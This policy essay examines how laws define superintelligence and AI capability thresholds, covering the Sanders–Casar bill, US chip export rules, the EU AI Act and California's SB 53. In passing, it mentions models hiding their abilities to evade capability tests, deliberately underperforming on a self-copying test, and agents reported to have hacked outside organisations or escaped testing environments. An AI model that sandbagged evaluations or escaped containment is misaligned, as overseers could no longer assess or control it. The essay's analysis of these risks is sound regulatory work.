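The definition of superintelligence covers systems that meet either of two tests. The first, "exceeds human cognition across domains", compares abilities and has the same difficulties as definitions of AGI, such as which domains count and which humans to compare against. The second, "capable of destroying humanity", concerns a result. Because either test is enough, the ban could cover a system that is not generally intelligent, such as one that only designs pathogens. That is a strength, since such a system might well arrive before a generally intelligent one.

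### Swapping the two definitions

If a court read the order's definition into the bill's ban, the ban would apply to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Selling a spam filter would then be illegal, because the filter meets every part of the statutory definition. A person sets its objective, which is to keep junk out of an inbox. It compares each message with a statistical model of earlier junk, predicts whether the message is junk, and moves junk to another folder, which changes a virtual environment. The same reasoning would ban satellite navigation that predicts traffic and most of the research that the Department of Energy has just funded.

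The ban might also fail to cover superintelligence, its real target. The US statute contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", which Weitzel criticised for leaving out systems that pursue their own goals. A superintelligence that had adopted its own goal, or its maker, could therefore argue that the ban did not apply to the system, even though the ban would still cover the spam filter.

Replacing the order's definition with the bill's could remove ordinary systems from oversight. Suppose an agency required officials to test Super Intelligence for errors before using it to decide benefit claims. Under the order's definition, the rule would cover an ordinary program that scores claims. The bill's definition would exclude that program, because it doesn't exceed human cognition across domains and can't destroy humanity. It would also exclude almost every other system that agencies use today,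 and officials could go on using the program without testing it.

| System | Order's "Super Intelligence" | Bill's "superintelligence" | Bill's precursor characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that scores benefit claims | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spam filter that learns from a user's corrections | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if such learning counts as modifying its own functions |
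| GPT-6 Astra | Covered | Open to dispute, like its status as AGI | Probably covered, if being able to deceive people is enough |
| A system better than people in every field that has set its own goals | Doubtful | Covered | Very probably covered |

Neither substitution has any legal effect today. The order's definition applies only within the order and does not change any statute. The bill is still a proposal, and its definition of superintelligence would apply only to the bill itself. When a statute defines a term, courts use that definition.

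Confusion over the word "superintelligence" would become a legal problem only if Congress restricted it without defining it. Courts would then look for the word's ordinary meaning. After a few years of federal documents that call every chatbot Super Intelligence, a developer's lawyer could argue that the word has no settled meaning and that the restriction is too vague to enforce. Congress can easily prevent this by defining the word in any law that uses it.

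### The lawyer's case against banning an outcome

A good definition is still hard to write. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post from a discussion forum on AI risk, criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. It predates the Sanders–Casar bill, but its argument applies to the phrase "capable of destroying humanity".

The lawyer first argues that if a rule applies only when the outcome occurs, nobody will be left to enforce it. Laws on other serious dangers apply earlier. European data protection law allows a fine for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended.

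The lawyer's second point is about incentives. Another forum contributor, TsviBT, had asked why a fuzzy definition of AGI is a problem when the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. The lawyer replies that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, and that fear of prison keeps most people far from the line. In the lawyer's view, an AGI ban would probably look more like the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which threatens companies mostly with fines and applies when they sell or use a system, not when they develop one. Companies would comply on paper while building systems ever closer to the prohibited ones. The lawyer compares them to multinationals that arrange their taxes to stay just within the law and, by the post's rough guess, achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to stop.

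A ban on systems "capable of" destroying humanity can apply before any destruction happens, just as a regulator can refuse a drug that could kill patients before it has killed any, so the timing argument is weaker than it looks. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require firms to submit plans and get approval in advance, the kind of early check the lawyer wants.

It would still be hard to prove that a system meets the definition. An official can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but nobody can test whether it could end humanity. The official would have to rely on a forecast, the company would hire experts with a different forecast, and a judge would have to choose between them. Meanwhile, the company could keep making the system more capable, since no single improvement would clearly make it meet the definition.

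Still, a definition by outcome covers dangers that its drafters never thought of, and a company can't escape it by altering a feature. Congress turned to effects in its 2025 hemp law for that reason. Vagueness can also make careful firms more cautious, because they can't tell exactly how far they may go. The lawyer's tax example supports this more than the post indicates, since tax planners get so close to the legal limit partly because tax law describes it in such detail.

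### Banning the precursors

The lawyer would ban the abilities that make a catastrophe possible and set a precise threshold for each. The post's examples are systems that copy themselves without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically, and it stresses that these are not formal proposals. A company would break the law by crossing a threshold, whatever it intended and whether or not anyone was harmed. The post also proposes penalties too heavy for a company to write off as a business cost.

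Unlike an outcome definition, such a threshold can be set well below the point of danger. Suppose an ability becomes catastrophic at 100 on some scale and tests can understate it by up to 20 points. If the law bans systems that score 100 or more, a system that scores 99 is legal, though its true level could be 119. If the law bans systems that score 80 or more, the highest legal score is 79 and the true level can't exceed 99. Companies will still build systems that score up to 79, but this no longer matters much. The drawback is that the law also bans harmless systems that score between 80 and 100.

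The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach with its second group, but Roll Call's description includes no clear thresholds. The bill's text may qualify the traits. Taken literally, they would cover even simple software. The chatbot ELIZA convinced many users that it was intelligent, which is a kind of deception. A program that bluffs at poker deceives people by design, and software that learns from its users modifies its own functions.

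Weapons "uplift" poses a different problem, because the ability that helps someone design a chemical weapon overlaps with the one that helps a chemist design a medicine. Casar hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs, so the law would have to specify how much help is too much, and for whom. Companies have worked on this question for years in their safety policies, and their answers differ, but the policies at least set levels. A law that only lists traits could ban much of the AI now on sale, and a court or a later Congress would probably narrow it.

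Precise thresholds have their own weaknesses. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official self-copying test while retaining most of the skill, or choose a testing setup that brings out less of what the model can do. A list of precursors also omits any that nobody has thought of yet. The bill's use of both methods therefore makes sense, because officials could rely on measurable precursors in ordinary cases and keep the broader definition for a system that is plainly dangerous but fits none of them.

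The lawyer's model is arms control, which uses exact figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is looser than the post suggests. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to plan their checks, and the figures do not limit what a country may own. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, not a treaty. More importantly, an inspector can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed scale for deception. Computing power is the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI, and an inspector can estimate it by counting chips. But the lawyer regards compute caps as the blunt proxy that legislators will resort to if nobody defines the precursors, and expects companies to find ways around the caps.

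## How regulators have kept definitions from being used to escape rules

The lawyer who wants precise thresholds for AI precursors expects companies to find ways around caps on computing power. Companies have already found ways around US controls on selling AI chips to China, and the government responded by changing what it measured. Regulators have other defences too. The FDA considers a product's intended use, not just its label. The proposed EU restriction on PFAS covers a whole family of chemicals, and the AI Act requires companies to record their reasons for exempting their own systems. Some laws also let officials add individual products to a category, or require them to review the category regularly.

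### Chips built to fit under the line

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It wanted to slow China's military modernisation, which it thought large AI models would speed up. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its performance score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its link speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.

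Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600, so it met both tests. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance but a link speed of 400. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

The link-speed test was sensible because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links delay them. But engineers can work around slow links, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

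In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test. Its new rule restricts any chip that exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", which is the performance score divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. BIS said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds". The table's remaining figures, for the less powerful of the rule's two groups, come from Export Compliance Daily.

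| Group | A chip belongs if it has |
|---|---|
| More powerful | A performance score of 4,800 or more, **or** a score of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | A score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, **or** a score of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The density limit stops a manufacturer from escaping the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. A chip that scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres has a density, or score divided by area, of 6. Splitting it into three equal chips gives each a score of 1,600 but leaves the density at 6, so the rule covers all three. To escape, each would need a density below 3.2 and so an area of more than 500 square millimetres, and the three together would use almost twice as much silicon as the original. A manufacturer could instead sell chips that score below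 1,600, but the buyer would need many more of them.

### What the new measure achieved

Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | Density | 2022 tests | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | About 19 | Not covered | Covered |
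| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20's score is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under the 3.2 that would have brought it under the rule anyway. Nvidia also restored the fast links because the rule no longer measured link speed.

The new measure still worked much better than the old one. The A800 fell outside the 2022 rule while keeping all of the A100's processing performance, whereas the H20 has about 15% of the H800's. Companies will always design to the edge of a published limit, but regulators can influence how much performance they have to give up to stay within it.

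The H20 is more capable than its score implies because it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed matters most for the computation a trained model does to answer questions, and reasoning models do a lot of it. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences.

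Policy loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's performance score. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for it case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 is still in the restricted category, but the government changed the consequence of being in it, which no definition can prevent.

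The 2023 rule was also too broad. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that it covers powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as the chips developers need to train frontier models. To limit this effect, BIS let companies export some of the chips near the threshold after notifying the government. A third criterion, whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, spares weaker consumer chips, but it gives sellers a reason to be careful about how they advertise, as makers of wristbands must be.

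### "And" or "or"

The 2022 rule joined its tests with "and", so Nvidia could avoid it with chips that missed just one of them. The 2023 rule joined its main limits with "or", so a chip has to stay under both to avoid it. Other rules in this field also depend on whether one condition is enough. California's heavier duties apply only above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether one condition or two had to be met before OpenAI's safeguards were required.

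Suppose a regulator has three tests for dangerous models. Each test catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 70% | 5% |
| Any of the three is enough | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| All three are necessary | 34.3% | About 0.01% |

If the three tests are joined by "or", a dangerous model escapes only when all of them miss it, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). However, the category then includes nearly three times as many harmless models as it would with a single test. Real tests will miss more dangerous models than this because their mistakes tend to coincide. A model that hides its abilities might go undetected by every capability test, so three capability tests add less protection than a capability test combined with a compute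 threshold and a count of users.

Combining measures like this also makes a category harder to redefine, because anyone who wants a system excluded has to win the argument over each measure separately. In the bank case, by contrast, Congress raised a single threshold, for total assets, and that exempted SVB from a whole set of requirements.

Joining criteria with "or" suits rules whose first consequence is mild, such as a notification. For a ban, a regulator might reasonably ask for more than one kind of evidence.

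### Adding a model by decision

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model can enter the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, in either of two ways. Technical evaluations can show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or the European Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The second route lets the Commission include models whose developers stop just below the threshold. The small distilled model in the earlier worked example, at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would start in the ordinary tier, but the Commission could move it to the upper tier if it had kept most of its parent's ability.

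Officials can designate a model on their own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, and the European Commission's help desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor. Officials can also designate a model that its provider should have reported but didn't, so staying silent protects a company less than it does under New York City's hiring law.

The provider of a model above the threshold has to show that it is an exception, while the Commission has to justify designating a model below it. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, as the titanium dioxide manufacturers did, or ask the Commission to reassess it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the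 Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start therefore has no new reason to offer and probably has to go to court.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026, four months after enforcement began. That is not surprising, since the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The model evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Officials have to find dangerous models below the threshold themselves, because providers only have to report models above it.

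Regulators have some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

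The Commission has acted faster using a simpler power under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It can impose extra duties on online platforms and search engines that it designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Officials had to decide that a chatbot counts as a search engine, which widened the category. But they didn't have to prove that ChatGPT was dangerous, and OpenAI itself had declared that the service exceeded the user threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing risks to minors and to elections.

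Designation is also limited because it only moves a model from one tier to another. It would have no effect on a model that a laboratory is still testing if the Act doesn't cover such models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

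### A duty to look again

Designation applies to individual models. When advances in technology move a whole class of models past a threshold, the threshold itself has to change. Laws differ on who changes it and when they must consider doing so.

| Category | Who can change it | When they must review it |
|---|---|---|
| US chip thresholds | BIS, which can put a new rule into force before the public comments | No fixed date |
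| EU compute threshold for systemic risk | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | "When necessary" |
| EU list of high-risk uses | The Commission, with the same right of objection | Every year |
| California's "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" | The Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Every year from 2027 |

BIS has the most discretion and replaced its measure within about a year. If it had only lowered the permitted link speed from 600 to 300 GB/s, Nvidia could have slowed its links again. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to plan for this kind of replacement, as well as for revising a metric or updating its value.

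The EU AI Act both allows and requires the Commission to amend its thresholds. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" do so when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, so the duty is hard to enforce. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Bertuzzi saw the Commission's delay in changing the threshold as an early test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. For example, a threshold that changes during a training run can change a developer's duties after it has spent the money.

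California's law requires a yearly report that can recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) illustrates the reason for the report with DeepSeek's models, which would fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. Legislators removed that power to meet objections to the bill. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Leaving the definitions to legislators is defensible, since an attorney general could otherwise bring a whole industry under the law without a vote. But legislatures can be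 slow to fix a definition, as with the hemp law, which took Congress seven years to correct.

In a November 2026 report advising California on how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues list which companies the rules should cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. They urge California to improve its ability to evaluate models, to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two matter for the yearly review because the department can't recommend a better definition without knowing which models below the threshold have caused trouble, and developers below the threshold don't have to report incidents to the state.

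ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, even for the developers it covers, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the choice to require disclosures instead of approvals, partly because disclosure should produce the information that lawmakers need to refine the law. Both can be right, but disclosures that nobody checks are a poor basis for a new definition.

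A duty to review can lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones. The EU's procedure could raise the compute threshold, as France and Germany want, or lower it. A regular review sets a date by which officials have to give reasons, which makes it harder for them to change the rules quietly or quietly fail to change them.

### Letting someone else classify

Carmakers, AI developers and New York City employers are all the first to decide unclear cases about their own systems. Having an outsider decide removes the conflict of interest, but the outsider still needs information that only the company has.

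Chip sellers also classify their own products, because BIS could not examine every part in the electronics trade. For certain chips just below the top group, the 2023 rule requires sellers to notify BIS before exporting to China, and BIS can then demand a licence. Officials can therefore review the borderline products, which sellers are most likely to have classified in their own favour, without reviewing the rest.

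An AI law could borrow this approach by requiring developers to notify the regulator of any model above, say, half of the compute threshold. Officials would then know which models to examine for designation. For a model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would submit one extra form, and officials would receive an estimate of the model's training compute.

Outside judges need expertise that is found mostly inside the industry. BIS revised its chip thresholds after extensive discussion with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators should be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. By the time Singer and colleagues' report appeared, one of its writers had moved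 to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves illustrate how few people know the field well and that the companies want to hire them, though they aren't evidence of bias in the report.

The medical panels that widened disease definitions had the same problem, and disclosure did not solve it. A panel is more trustworthy if it has members from several fields, publishes its reasons and doesn't depend on one company for access. The EU's scientific panel meets some of these conditions, but nobody can judge how it uses its independence until it issues an alert.

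### What it costs in law

Each of these defences gives officials more discretion or makes a rule harder to read. Companies can fairly object when they can't tell in advance whether a rule covers them. US courts can strike down a law that carries penalties if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. EU courts apply a similar principle of legal certainty.

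The 2022 chip rule immediately drew complaints that it was too complex and too broad, which BIS answered in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another said that someone would have to analyse or mark each of tens of millions of affected items. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

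BIS denied that the rule was so hard to follow, but it simplified the calculation anyway. It also removed the 2022 rule's catch-all clause, which covered any other item on the export control list that matched or exceeded the chip thresholds and left sellers to work out what those items were. The 2023 version names them in nine entries. Catch-all clauses appeal to regulators worried about avoidance, but BIS gave this one up within a year because naming the items did the same job with less confusion.

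Commenters also objected that BIS had acted before consulting the public. The agency replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. This is a strong argument for skipping notice on export controls, because a purchase can't be undone. It is weaker for a compute threshold, because a developer can't stockpile training runs in the same way, although it could rush to launch a model if the rules exempted existing ones.

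Precise thresholds and official discretion both have drawbacks, so a regulator can combine them. Most companies can tell from a published numerical threshold whether the rules apply to them, and a power of designation lets officials bring in the few that sit just below it for no good reason. The threshold limits how often officials have to use their judgement, and a duty to give reasons lets a court check that judgement when they do.

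But court review is slow. The final judgment on titanium dioxide came about six years after its classification, and AI models are often out of date within a year or two. Unless a court suspended a mistaken designation in the meantime, the provider might win its case long after withdrawing the model. The Commission's own reassessment is much quicker, but a provider can request it only if it has new reasons. Letting providers challenge the original reasoning once, within a few weeks of the decision, would make designation fairer without making it easier to escape.
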